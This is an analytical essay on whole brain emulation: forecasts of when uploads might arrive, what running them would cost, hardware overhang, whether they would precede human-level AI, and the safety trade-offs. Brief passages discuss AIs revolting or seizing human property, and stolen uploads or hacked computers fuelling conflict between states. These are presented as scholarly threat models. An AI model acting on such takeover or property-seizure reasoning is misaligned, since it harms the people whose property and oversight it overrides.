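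Researchers tuned a model of the human brain to scans that track changes in blood flow, and its simulated signals correlated with the real ones at 0.75 across the cortex. After further training, its predictions of how people would rate emotional images correlated with their actual ratings at about 0.66. These are weak tests of the simulated neurons, because each measurement averages over hundreds of thousands of cells and a vast number of wirings could give the same averages. The model has as many neurons as a human brain, but the scans recorded none of the individual synapses that would hold a particular person's memories.

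## When could it happen, and how suddenly?

Forecasts of the first human emulation range from the late 2040s to well into the twenty-second century. They differ partly because some predict when a computer could run an emulation and others predict when somebody will have made one. The upload transition also requires emulations to be cheap, so neither kind of forecast dates it. In 2016, Hanson forecast cheap emulations "within perhaps a century".

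### The roadmap's hardware dates

Sandberg and Bostrom calculated when a fixed sum of money would buy enough computing for each level of detail. They estimated how much memory and processing each level needs, then extended past price trends until the sum could pay for it. Memory per dollar had been growing tenfold every 4.8 years. Processing per dollar had grown tenfold every 3.7 years in supercomputers but only every 6.4 years in ordinary computers, so they gave two dates for it. These are the dates for a budget of $1 million:

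| Level of detail | Enough memory | Enough processing, faster trend | Enough processing, slower trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (spiking neural network) | 2019 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 (electrophysiology) | 2019 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 (metabolome) | 2029 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 10 (single molecules) | 2069 | 2111 | 2201 |

If prices fall exponentially, a tenfold error in the requirements moves a date by only about five years, so they thought rough estimates were good enough. Similarly, a larger budget of $1 billion brings the processing dates forward by 11 years on the faster trend and 19 years on the slower one.

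They concluded that if level 5 is detailed enough, human emulation "should be possible before mid-century", and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. Even a $1 million project would meet that deadline on the faster trend, but on the slower trend only a $1 billion project would, in 2049.

The faster trend has already failed. It implied that $1 million would buy 10^18 operations a second in 2019. Nvidia's H100 processor, which came out three years later, does about 6.7 × 10^13 operations a second on this kind of work, so reaching 10^18 would take about 15,000 of them, costing about $450 million at roughly $30,000 each. The slower trend was much closer. It implied that this speed would cost $1 billion in 2023, when the H100s alone would have cost about half that.

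The memory forecast was also far too optimistic. By the roadmap's figures, Level 4 needs 8,000 terabytes, which would cost $1 million only if memory were about 12 cents a gigabyte. Working memory still costs many times that. For the models that researchers now consider, storing the synapses takes more processors than doing the arithmetic, although Sandberg and Bostrom thought processing would be the more serious problem. A computer's rated speed is also a poor guide to how fast a simulation will run, as the slow Fudan University simulation showed.

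More importantly, an emulation could arrive long after the hardware to run it. By the roadmap's estimates, computers in 2008 could already run a fairly simple model of a honey bee's 950,000 neurons. Eighteen years later nobody has emulated a bee, or even a worm. On the slower trend, processors could still be ready "before mid-century", but the past eighteen years give little reason to think that the rest of the work will be done by then.

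### Sandberg's Monte Carlo model

A later model tried to include the rest of the work. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random scenarios and recorded when an emulation arrived in each. Every scenario combines a date for hardware, a date for scanning, and a date for the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model. The emulation arrives when the slowest of them is ready:

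T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

To find the hardware date, the program picks a level of detail at random, centred on detailed electrophysiology and usually within a level or so of it. This level determines how much computing the emulation needs. The program then picks a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely, and fits an S-shaped curve to a random resample of historical data on computing prices. The curve levels off because physics must eventually limit computers. Hardware is ready when the budget buys enough computing to run one emulation at human speed.

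The other two dates depend on when large-scale research begins, which the program picks at random from the next 30 years. Scanning then takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten, on the reasoning that it resembles other big engineering projects such as sequencing the human genome. The time needed for the neuroscience has a standard deviation of 30 years, because nobody knows what kind of problem it will turn out to be.

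For example, suppose research begins in 2030, scanning takes 12 years to develop, the neuroscience takes 35, and the hardware is ready in 2055. Emulation then arrives in 2065, when the neuroscience is finished. By that time, the scanners will have been ready for 23 years and the computers for ten.

In half of the model's scenarios where emulation arrives, it does so before 2064. The middle half of the arrival dates fall between 2053 and 2080, and the chance of arrival before 2040 is only 2.4%. Hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In a fifth of the scenarios, computers never become good enough. The model assumes that the brain is computable and that scans can capture what matters, so it does not estimate the probability that emulation is possible.

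Sandberg says the results largely combine his own guesses and should be taken with "a great deal of salt". The assumptions about computing matter most. Using an older set of price data moves the median only slightly, to 2059. But replacing the S-curve with a plain exponential moves it to 2115, because an exponential fitted to the whole record misses the faster progress after 2000. Sandberg writes that such alternatives do not change the conclusions drastically, but a shift of half a century seems drastic to me, at least for anyone wondering whether to expect uploads in their lifetime.

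The model also leaves out memory, on the assumption that there will be enough of it many years before there is enough processing power. As with the roadmap, this assumption now looks wrong. According to a footnote, a project willing to run its emulation slowly could succeed earlier with a smaller computer. Running slowly helps when processing power is the limit, but much less when memory is, because even a slow emulation has to store every synapse.

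### What neuroscientists expect

In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed neuroscientists mainly about how brains store long-term memories, but also about when someone would emulate a worm, a mouse and a human. They emailed researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory, and people listed in the programmes of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Between August and October 2024, 312 people responded and 230 finished the survey.

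Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that an emulation would exist. The medians were:

| Animal | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The survey defined an emulation strictly, as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that nobody could tell its behaviour from the original's. A generic human emulation might not meet that definition and could arrive earlier.

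The date for human emulation is less precise than it looks, because respondents had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Someone who expected it in 2112 would have had to answer 2125.

They also disagreed about whether emulation from a preserved brain would work. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that a detailed structural map of one animal's brain, combined with recordings of activity only from other members of its species, would be enough in theory for an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory. The median rose to 62% if the recordings came from the same animal. On the easier question of whether a well-preserved brain would keep enough information to decode at least some memories, answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few were near the median of 41%.

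Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the conference group replied. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that emulation enthusiasts replied at a higher rate. A bigger problem is that knowing how synapses work doesn't make someone good at predicting the price of microscopes in 2070. The survey also closed before Google released PATHFINDER, the software that made checking traced neurons 84 times as fast. Still, the respondents work on the relevant problems, and most have no project that depends on an early date.

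### An estimate for the late 2040s

Schons is more optimistic. In 2026 he estimated that, with about $100 million in funding, a well-validated emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, could arrive in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

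Schons calls these timelines optimistic and gives them wide margins of error. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would extend the forecast to the end of the century. The estimate is for a generic human brain. Nobody will be able to collect enough data from one person, so he expects modellers to pool data from many people.

The cost of mapping gives a rough check on the date. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent maps of small animals cost about $100. If that 165-fold fall took 40 years, the cost halved about every five and a half years. Checking traced mouse neurons still costs about $1,000 each. A $30 billion human map would have to cost 35 cents per neuron, nearly 3,000 times less, which would take about 60 years at the historical rate. If PATHFINDER delivers its full speedup on human tissue,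 the cost would still have to fall about 34-fold, which would take until the early 2050s at that rate. Comparing different animals this way is crude, but it suggests that the late 2040s are possible only if sudden improvements like PATHFINDER keep coming.

Schons's forecast differs most from the survey's on the gap between mouse and human emulation. He expects about 10 to 15 years between them, while the survey's medians are 60 years apart. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, and Schons thinks building more of the same equipment can deal with most of that difference. This works for mapping but not for recording activity, so his plan relies on inferring a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, which he describes as speculative. If researchers can do this in mice, human emulation could follow quickly. Otherwise, the survey's longer gap looks more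 realistic.

| Forecast | Central date | Range | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Before 2050 | None given | Hardware for a level 5 emulation |
| Sandberg | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 (middle half) | A human emulation, if possible at all |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2125 | 2075 to 2200 (10% and 90% confidence) | A human emulation that behaves like the original |
| Schons | Late 2040s | Up to 50 years later | A generic human emulation |

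The second half of this century seems a more reasonable guess than the first, unless AI greatly speeds up the research. None of the forecasts justifies much confidence in a particular decade.

### From the first upload to an affordable one

The first upload could be far too expensive to employ. The following illustration shows how long it might take for the price to fall. Assume that an upload running at human speed needs 20,000 processors of the H100 class, the middle of the range estimated earlier, and that renting one costs $2 an hour:

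20,000 × $2 = $40,000 an hour

If an ordinary worker earns $40 an hour, the upload costs 1,000 times as much. Suppose the cost of running it halves every h years. The time until the upload costs no more than the worker is

h × log₂(40,000 / 40) ≈ 10 × h

If the cost halves every two and a half years, which is an assumed rate, this takes 25 years, until about 2051. If it halves every five years, this takes 50 years, until about 2076. On the roadmap's trend for memory prices, which has turned out too optimistic, it would take only 14 years.

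Other errors matter less. If an upload needs 40,000 processors instead of 20,000, the date is one halving time later, and if it needs 10,000, the date is one halving time earlier. For a specialist who earns $300 an hour, the gap closes in about 18 years at the middle rate instead of 25, so uploads would enter the best-paid jobs first.

These years count from 2026, not from the first upload, because computers get cheaper whether or not an upload exists. If researchers made one in 2035, it would still cost about $3,300 an hour at the middle rate, and employers would have to wait another 16 years for it to be as cheap as an ordinary worker. One first made in 2060 would be cheaper than an ordinary worker from the start.

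### The last technology to arrive

As Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out in 2008, how suddenly the transition begins depends on which necessary technology matures last. If computing matures last, researchers will already have scanned brains and learned how to model them. They will emulate larger and larger animals as computers improve, and the public will see human emulation coming. The first uploads will be few, slow and expensive.

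If the last obstacle to emulation is scanning resolution, interpreting the scans or modelling neurons, computers may already be more than powerful enough by the time researchers overcome it. This surplus computing power is called a hardware overhang. Researchers might then move quickly from emulating simple animals to emulating people, using small projects and ordinary computers, and society would have little time to prepare.

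Sandberg and Bostrom treat a shortage of scanning capacity as a problem that money can solve. A laboratory that can scan one cubic millimetre can scan a whole brain by buying more microscopes, so the date depends on how much governments or investors spend. Money helps much less with a gap in knowledge. Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) explains that some research has to happen in sequence, because scientists need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. So ten thousand people probably can't do in one year what a thousand could do in ten.

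The post summarises *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), which examines the claim that cheap hardware will soon lead to human-level AI. Shulman and Sandberg argue that if the software is easy to write, the first such AI will appear as soon as a leading project can afford enough hardware, with little left over to run copies. If the software is hard to write, hardware will keep improving in the meantime, and whoever succeeds will be able to run many copies or very fast ones at once. An early transition should therefore be gradual and a late one abrupt. The post adds that emulation could also bring abrupt change if slow progress in neuroscience delays it.

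Sandberg's 2014 model estimates how many emulations $1 million would buy on the day the first one becomes possible. It assumes that emulations could compete with people at roughly $1 million each. When hardware is the last requirement to be met, $1 million always buys between a thousandth of an emulation and one. When scanning or neuroscience is last, it most often buys fewer than 1,000, but sometimes billions.

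The highest figures are hard to believe. They come from scenarios in which the brain is unexpectedly simple and computing becomes extremely cheap. At the top of the model's 90% range for 2100, one dollar buys 3 × 10^52 operations a second. A footnote in the paper gives a physical limit of about 10^50 bits a second per kilogram of computer, so the dollar would have to buy a computer weighing hundreds of kilograms. But even a thousandfold overhang would be enough to change a labour market very quickly.

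In the same 2014 model, change can be both late and smooth, a combination that *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) says is hard to argue for coherently. Hardware-limited scenarios tend to come later than the others because some emulations need so much computing that everything else is ready first. With the plain exponential curve, emulation typically arrives around 2115 and the overhang is generally mild. Late change is abrupt only if computers have become cheap enough in the meantime, and for brain emulation that depends on how much detail is needed, which nobody knows yet.

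### Hanson's argument against delay

Hanson drew a practical conclusion from the same reasoning in *Extropy* sixteen years earlier. If politicians delay work on uploading while computers keep improving, uploads will be cheaper to copy and able to run faster when they arrive than they would have been without the delay. The change will then be more sudden, and Hanson thinks sudden changes carry a greater risk of war and social upheaval.

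Hanson argues that it would also be more unequal. If hardware is so cheap that even the earliest uploads run very fast, they can gain years of experience before anyone else has been scanned, and employers would know that they work well. Billions of copies of "the first few dozen uploads" might then fill almost every kind of job, leaving few openings for equally talented people scanned later. He therefore suggests that people who want a fair transition should try to speed up the technology.

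In a footnote, Hanson contrasts this with nanotechnology, meaning machines that build objects atom by atom. He expects a delay in nanotechnology to make the change less sudden, because ordinary manufacturing would improve in the meantime and the new machines would be less of an advance on it. With uploads, the hardware they run on would improve during the delay.

Delay has this effect only if the first upload arrives after the year when running one would first cost less than a worker's wage. If researchers can make an upload before then, the transition has to wait for cheaper hardware, and a short delay in making the first upload doesn't change when it starts. In the illustration, costs halve every two and a half years and fall below the wage in about 2051. The transition would therefore start in about 2051 even if the first upload were postponed from 2035 to 2045. Postponing it from 2055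 to 2065 would let the same money run 16 times as many copies on the first day.

The argument about inequality is weaker, because delay could also make scanning cheaper. One of Hanson's conditions for a few uploads to dominate is that making an upload costs much more than copying one. Schons describes such a situation, in which each human wiring map after the first still costs tens of billions of dollars. If uploads arrived at that price, all the copies would be of a handful of people, however slowly the first uploads ran. If scanning improved for another 20 years first, thousands of people might upload at about the same time and compete. A ban that stopped work on scanning but not on computers would have the effect Hanson fears, but a ban only on running human emulations might not, because scanning could keep improving.

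Delay also gives people time to follow Hanson's advice, such as relying less on wages and more on other assets, or writing laws about copies. Many won't use the time well. But he is comparing a sudden transition later with a gradual one sooner, and the transition can be gradual only if uploads arrive while computing is still expensive.

### With data scarce and memory expensive

Researchers don't yet have the data to build a human emulation, and even if they could build one, it would cost about a thousand times too much to employ. The overhang that Hanson, Shulman and Sandberg worried about doesn't exist yet for uploads. It will appear only if computing, and especially memory, becomes cheap enough before the data problem is solved. The table below extends the illustration from $40,000 an hour in 2026.

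| Year of the first upload | Hourly cost if it halves every 2.5 years | Hourly cost if it halves every 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | $3,300 | $11,500 |
| 2048 (close to Schons's date) | $90 | $1,900 |
| 2064 (Sandberg's median) | $1 | $200 |

At the faster rate, an upload made in 2048 would already be affordable in well-paid jobs, and one made in 2064 would cost less than nearly every human worker from its first day. The $350 million a year needed to run a single upload today could run about 37,000 of them in 2064. At the slower rate, even the 2064 upload would cost five times an ordinary wage, and uploads would spread gradually from the best-paid jobs to lower-paid ones. Memory prices may therefore affect how sudden the transition is as much as progress in neuroscience does.

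Even if the hardware is affordable, someone has to manufacture it. Running a thousand uploads would take 20 million of today's processors. If chips have improved a thousandfold by the time uploads arrive, existing data centres could hold a large population, and owners would only have to switch them over from other work. If chips have improved just enough for uploads to break even, the population can grow only as fast as factories can build more hardware.

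The shortage of data involves two obstacles. The first is structural scanning, where Carboncopies sees enormous advances over the past decade. Progress there depends mostly on money and equipment, so it should be easy to follow. The second is our limited knowledge of the rules that determine how structure produces activity and how synapses change over days and years. This could delay the field for decades until one good idea solves the problem. The surprise scenario depends on a breakthrough of this kind.

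But the first human upload itself is unlikely to be a complete surprise. A breakthrough in the rules would probably show up first in flies, fish or mice. Scanning a human brain would still take thousands of microscopes or a long wait, and governments and investors would notice a project costing tens of billions of dollars. They might, however, have little time between the first successful upload and the millionth.

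## Would it come before human-level AI, and does the order matter?

Cheap uploads would transform the economy only if nothing else could already do the same work for less. Hanson told MIT IDE that *The Age of Em* analyses what the world looks like "if this is the first kind of cheap human level AI". As of late 2026, uploads look very unlikely to come first, because AI systems already do much of the work of professional programmers and nobody has yet emulated a worm.

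### Hanson's premise in late 2026

Hanson supposed in Extropy that designing a mind would prove harder than copying one. He added in a footnote that the computers of 1994 might already have been good enough to run a slow AI contract lawyer, if the software had existed.

AI developers found a route that the essay didn't consider. They train large neural networks on vast amounts of text and on tasks with checkable answers, and the training adjusts the networks' internal values until they perform well. As with an upload, nobody has to understand how the finished network thinks. Hanson may have been right that intelligence is very hard to understand, but this has held AI back much less than he thought it might.

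Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed about half the time at some programming tasks that would take a person years or even decades. These are tasks that have easy-to-check results and don't require many new ideas. At a 90% success rate, the tasks would be much shorter, more like hours or days. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) tracks a later milestone, when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. One of the project's forecasters moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028.

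Even Schons's optimistic estimate for a generic human emulation is the late 2040s. According to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, researchers tend to believe that the first human-level AI won't come from emulation.

Hanson said in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*). In Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, an interview ten years after his book, he says he now fears that the age of em will come later than he had hoped, because he expects civilisation to decline. He thinks the world's many small cultures used to compete, so that useful customs spread and harmful ones died out, but that a few huge cultures have now replaced them. He still sees a "substantial chance" that emulation will be the first human-level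 AI.

A long decline could give whole brain emulation another chance to arrive before human-level AI, because it would interrupt AI research as well as brain research. Without such a decline, the progress of AI since 2019 is strong evidence against human-level AI taking another century.

### How soon could uploads follow AI?

Emulation might arrive soon after human-level AI, since AI could do much of the remaining research. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, estimates how long that research would take. It assumes that superintelligent AI, meaning AI more capable than any person, traces the neurons, writes the software and designs the experiments. The laboratory work would still take time, however well it was planned.

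| Step | What takes the time | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the rules by which neurons respond and change | Each batch of neurons needs one to three months to mature before testing | 3 to 12 |
| Test the method on mice | Scanning at least one brain, emulating it and checking its behaviour | 2 to 4 |
| Scan a person | Preparing, imaging and reconstructing the brain | 2 to 4 |

Most of these steps have to happen in order. Researchers can't properly test an emulated mouse until they know how its synapses change, and they shouldn't slice up a person's brain until the emulated mouse works. Slicing destroys the brain, so if they later discover that they forgot to label an important protein, they can't go back and label it. The steps in the table add up to 7 to 20 months. According to the memo, the work could take about six months if nearly everything works the first time, but more than a year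 is realistic.

Money would speed up the human scan more than any other part of the work. The imaging would take 16,000 microscope-years with the faster optics described earlier, which nobody has yet demonstrated at the necessary resolution. Finishing it in three months would require 64,000 microscopes, costing $11 billion to $16 billion. The chemical preparation would still take several weeks.

The memo is less convincing in arguing that even a superintelligence probably couldn't find a fundamentally better way to scan. Any scanner would have to extract about two petabytes of information from 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue, and no known signal could carry that much out of a living brain without damaging it. This is a strong argument that improving today's instruments wouldn't be enough, but it doesn't rule out devices that nobody has thought of yet, which the memo, by its own account,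 covers only briefly. A year or so is a reasonable estimate for known methods, but not a lower limit.

If the estimate is roughly right, AI could bring emulation forward by decades. As an illustration, if AI can carry out this whole programme by 2038, the first upload could follow in about 2040, well before Sandberg's median of 2064.

There would be few uploads at first, however. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100 processors by the end of 2026. If each upload needs 20,000 processors, all 40 million could run 2,000 uploads, and 1% could run 20. The stock forecast for the end of 2027 could run 5,000. The processors needed for one upload could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

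### Would emulation first be safer?

Some people who worry about advanced AI have hoped that emulation would come first, because they would trust an upload's motives more than an AI's. An upload would begin with the goals of the person scanned, whereas an AI system acquires its goals through training, and its developers can't be sure what those goals are. AISafety.info's *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?* suggests that this could make parts of the safety problem easier, and notes that Yudkowsky thinks emulations would probably be safer, even if unlikely.

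Salamon thinks emulation might help people build safe AI. For example, a project could scan a careful researcher whom colleagues had trusted for decades, run a hundred copies, and have them work out how to control AI before anyone built it. This would be useful even if the upload era lasted only a year or two.

The plan depends on the upload having the researcher's character. Drugs and small genetic differences can change how people think and feel, and small errors in an upload's learning rules could do the same. According to the memo, the result might be someone "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect copy would live in conditions no human has experienced, perhaps with great power, which has often corrupted people. The memo also argues that developers can inspect and test an AI system's internal states much more thoroughly than anyone can inspect a human's.

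The researcher's past conduct provides evidence that isn't available for a new AI system. An upload would also share one of AI's advantages, since engineers could record its entire internal state and repeat any test from the same starting point. But the philosopher Saad (2025) warns that trying to align emulations with human goals could wrong them if they deserve moral consideration. A safety team might want to stage a fake emergency a thousand times, see what the upload does, and erase its memory after each trial. Few people would agree to that, and it would likely damage the upload's trust in the team.

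Hiring more humans would also be a much cheaper way to get trusted work done. Running the upload costs $40,000 an hour. At five times human speed, about the fastest present hardware would allow by the memo's estimate, an hour of its thought costs $8,000. A senior human researcher costs about $200 an hour. A hundred copies of the upload would occupy two million processors, 5% of the forecast stock for the end of 2026.

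A more ambitious proposal is to make an upload steadily more intelligent, in the hope of producing a superintelligence that still cares about people. According to the memo, this probably wouldn't work, because some drugs already alter personality, and making someone much more intelligent would change the brain far more than those drugs do. Others would have AI developers study the upload as a working example of human values, but developers can already interview living people and run experiments with them without destroying anyone's brain.

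### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if emulation came first, the world would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one, first to uploads and then to AI. The second would still come because engineers would eventually design AI more efficient than a copied brain.

The comparison is easy to write down. Let a be the chance of catastrophe if AI comes first, e the chance of catastrophe when uploads arrive, and b the chance when AI arrives in a world that already has uploads. Emulation first is safer if

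1 − (1 − e) × (1 − b) < a

Suppose that a is 20% and e is 5% (all figures here are invented). If uploads' safety work lowers b to 10%, the total risk with emulation first is 14.5%, and the two transitions are safer than one. If it lowers b only to 18%, the total is 22.1%, and they are more dangerous. So uploads must both be safer than AI and make the later arrival of AI a good deal safer than it would otherwise have been.

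Uploads might give people more time to think before AI arrives. But they could also work on AI, and fast uploads might build it sooner. The effect would depend largely on who employed them.

In 2014, choosing which should come first meant choosing between two distant technologies. AI is now so far ahead that emulation could come first only if governments halted AI development, probably worldwide, until researchers finished the first upload. Companies and countries would have to stop improving AI systems that already worked better than emulations.

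The memo considers whether spending money on emulation now would help in such a pause. Suppose that the pause begins when AI is advanced enough to help build an upload in T months, that it has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and that earlier spending saves Δ months. The chance that the spending makes the difference, so that uploads arrive just before a collapse instead of just after it, is roughly

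Δ × h × e^(−hT)

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The memo estimates that $100 million would save about 0.3 months. If T is 12, the most favourable value of h is 1/12, and the result is still only about 0.9%. If the pause is very stable, uploads arrive in time anyway, and if it is very fragile, they arrive too late either way.

The memo estimates a 10% chance that uploads would be useful in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that politics would allow the pause, which makes the combined chance 1%. Both estimates are guesses, but emulation would look like a good safety investment only if they were much too low.

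### Brain research as a source of AI

Bostrom also objects that research on emulation could produce AI before it produces an upload. Researchers trying to copy whole brains will first learn how parts of the brain work. AI developers could use those partial results to build brain-inspired ("neuromorphic") AI with some of the brain's abilities but without a human's motives.

This changes the earlier example. Suppose a push for emulation has a chance q of producing brain-inspired AI first, and that such AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe because its builders have borrowed mechanisms they don't fully understand. Even using the more favourable figure of 14.5% for the risk if emulation comes first, the push is more dangerous than leaving emulation alone once q exceeds about 35%.

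*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful* takes this argument further. The post accepts that a true upload would be very helpful, perhaps enough to save humanity from dangerous AI, but argues that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, and that a project is far more likely to end up in that range than to finish. Even an accurate long-term model of one neuron could be a useful partial result. The post points to Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where a neuroscientist has described the goal as finding the brain's "core algorithm".

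Secrecy wouldn't easily solve the problem, since the work would take many years and many people, some of whom would leave for other jobs. The post also criticises using machine learning to fill gaps in a brain model. The resulting model might behave like the scanned person for 30 seconds, then diverge as its artificial learning rules took over. It would become more capable without becoming more human, which undermines the reason for wanting an upload.

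Sandberg and Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works on emulation, have argued that the danger is smaller than this. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, they concluded that emulation research might not help AI much, because copying a brain doesn't require knowing the algorithms it runs. As in Hanson's comparison with porting software, engineers who copy a mind without understanding it don't learn how to design a better one.

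The argument works for wiring maps but not for plasticity. An upload that could live or work for long would need the rules by which synapses change. Brains learn by these rules, so they are what an AI company would most like to copy. A project could do without them by building an upload whose synapses never change, but that upload would be unable to form lasting memories.

In the LessWrong comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful*, one researcher agrees with the main argument but defends brain mapping. The researcher argues that the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which is the dangerous part to understand. Human drives such as compassion come from other parts of the brain, where a few thousand small groups of neurons each do something different. Scientists characterise about ten of these groups a year, a rate at which finishing would take centuries.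 Wiring maps could show which groups to study first, and the findings might help developers give AI humane motives. The post concedes that mapping alone might do more good than harm.

The memo treats spillovers of any kind as a smaller risk. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, since neuroscience has contributed little to recent progress in AI. The memo and the post conflict less than they seem to, because a small project that makes little progress does little harm, while one that came close to an upload would have produced far more knowledge of the brain than exists now. Still, Bostrom's objection is weaker than it was in 2014, because AI developers have since made great progress with little help from brain research.

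### Theft and conflict

Uploads would bring dangers of their own, whichever technology came first. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that much depends on computer security. If owners can protect their processors, an upload can make copies only as fast as someone pays for hardware, and law and prices limit how many there are. But the best hackers will dominate the upload population if processing time is easy to steal. A government could not know how many copies its rivals were running on stolen machines, and might feel pressure to strike before those rivals became too strong.

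Eckersley and Sandberg think it is safer to develop brain emulation openly if the computers running uploads can be kept secure, perhaps because no single group would then have the technology to itself. If serious security flaws are unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous, since it would also help anyone who stole an upload or the machines to run it. They tentatively favour open research and free software, because there are some arguments that good security is possible.

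Thieves could steal an upload as well as the processors running it, and Hanson feared that pirates would torture stolen copies into working. At present, an upload's size would offer some protection. A model with long-term plasticity might take up 3.5 petabytes, which would take 32 days to copy at ten billion bits a second. The thieves would then need tens of thousands of processors to run it at human speed, so few besides governments and very large companies could use it. This protection would disappear as hardware became cheaper, at the same time as uploads became numerous.

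Eckersley and Sandberg think it would be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Many people might then have been scanned by the time someone learned how to run the scans. The first uploads would be a varied population instead of copies of one person, so no single mind would dominate. But the first human brain map would cost around $100 billion, so nobody is likely to build up such a collection of scans soon.

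Their advice to hurry conflicts with the fear of brain-inspired AI. A faster emulation programme might make uploads arrive more gently, but it would also sooner produce partial results useful for building such AI. When they wrote, one could think that emulation might arrive before human-level AI and so justify that risk, but this is much harder to believe now.

Hanson's remedy for conflict is to let uploads live under the same laws as everyone else, and a footnote to the 1994 essay extends this to any AI capable of wanting to revolt. He told Info-Tech Research Group that AIs which share our courts and banks might spare us because, once they had seized one group's property, they would have to wonder whose would be seized next. He is also less troubled than most by AI replacing humans, because he regards AIs as our descendants, which we make and pass our features on to.

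On this view, the order matters less. But the fear of being next deters parties from taking others' property only if they don't fully trust one another. A million copies of the same AI, or of the same loyal upload, might agree to take everyone else's property without fearing each other afterward. So shared institutions would restrain a varied population of minds much better than a uniform one.

### What would be left of the transition?

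If AI comes first, the argument from cheap labour is much weaker. Hanson's growth model applies to any machine that can replace a worker, so wages could fall and growth could speed up without uploads. Employers would use uploads only if they preferred an expensive copy of a person to a cheaper AI. At the memo's prices of $10 to $30 per million words or word fragments, a leading AI model can write a 2,000-word document for 3 to 9 cents. An upload that took three hours to write the same document would cost $120,000.

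Cheaper processors wouldn't close this gap, because they would make AI cheaper too. A more efficient upload might, and one suggested approach is to train a small neural network to imitate the full emulation. But a network trained only to match outputs would be a simulation of the person, and it might not stay faithful for months or years. According to the memo, AI is also likely to remain more efficient, since much of a brain's activity has nothing to do with abstract thought. Uploads might keep a few jobs in which customers insisted on a human, if those customers considered uploads human.

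People who want to go on living have a different reason to upload. Their uploads wouldn't have to earn money, only be affordable. If the cost of running an upload halved every two and a half years, it would be about $9,000 a year by 2064, which many retired people could pay out of savings. Hanson suggested in his 1994 essay that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, if the law made it easier to get permission to experiment on their brains.

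AI could still make it expensive to live as an upload. If the processors that run one upload could instead run a thousand profitable AI workers, people who wanted to live as uploads would have to outbid businesses for the hardware. Whether they could afford it would depend largely on how the wealth from AI was shared. A person with a generous income from it could buy centuries of life, but someone without that income would have no upload that could earn money by working.

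Uploads would also be a new class of persons, or at least of beings who said they were persons. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a press summary of an ethics paper by Sandberg, discusses the legal and moral status of copies running in parallel, and what it would mean to end one of them. By then courts might have years of experience with AI programs that could be copied and deleted, but those cases might not help much when two copies of a person claimed the same house. No AI program would have been married, owned a house, or voted before it was copied.

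Speed alone probably wouldn't let uploaded people keep pace with machines, which is another hope for uploading. A person running at five times human speed would have more time to think, but might still be unable to follow the machines' reasoning. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will take less than four years to go from handling nine in ten knowledge-work jobs to clearly surpassing the greatest human geniuses in nine fields out of ten, and a 25% chance that it will take less than one. Uploads could easily arrive only after this period is over.

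To keep up with a superintelligence, uploads would probably have to modify their own minds substantially. Being software would make this easier to try, since they could save a copy before each change and restore it if the change went wrong. But someone who changed enough to keep up might have little in common with the person who was scanned. It seems more realistic to hope that uploads could take part in a world that moved too fast for biological humans, with AI helping them to understand it.

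If AI has already taken over the work that copied people would have done, the remaining benefits of emulation are more modest. The main ones include running people faster, keeping backups and sending people through space. These would matter a great deal to the people who had them but much less to the economy. *The Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013) describes a first reaction that such abilities "don't seem like they change that much", but goes on to say that this undersells emulation. Emulation could also keep its scientific value. Schons thinks brain models could help researchers study disease and consciousness, because they would be as biologically realistic as a brain but as easy to manipulate as software.

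The earlier reasons for treating the transition as a distinct event therefore fare very differently.

| Reason | If AI comes first |
|---|---|
| Factories can make workers | AI has already brought this change |
| The economic impact would be immense | Mostly lost, because uploads add little to the work that AI does |
| Human minds make the effects predictable | Lost for the economy, but still a guide to how uploads would behave until they edited themselves |
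| The goal is well defined and progress is measurable | Unchanged |
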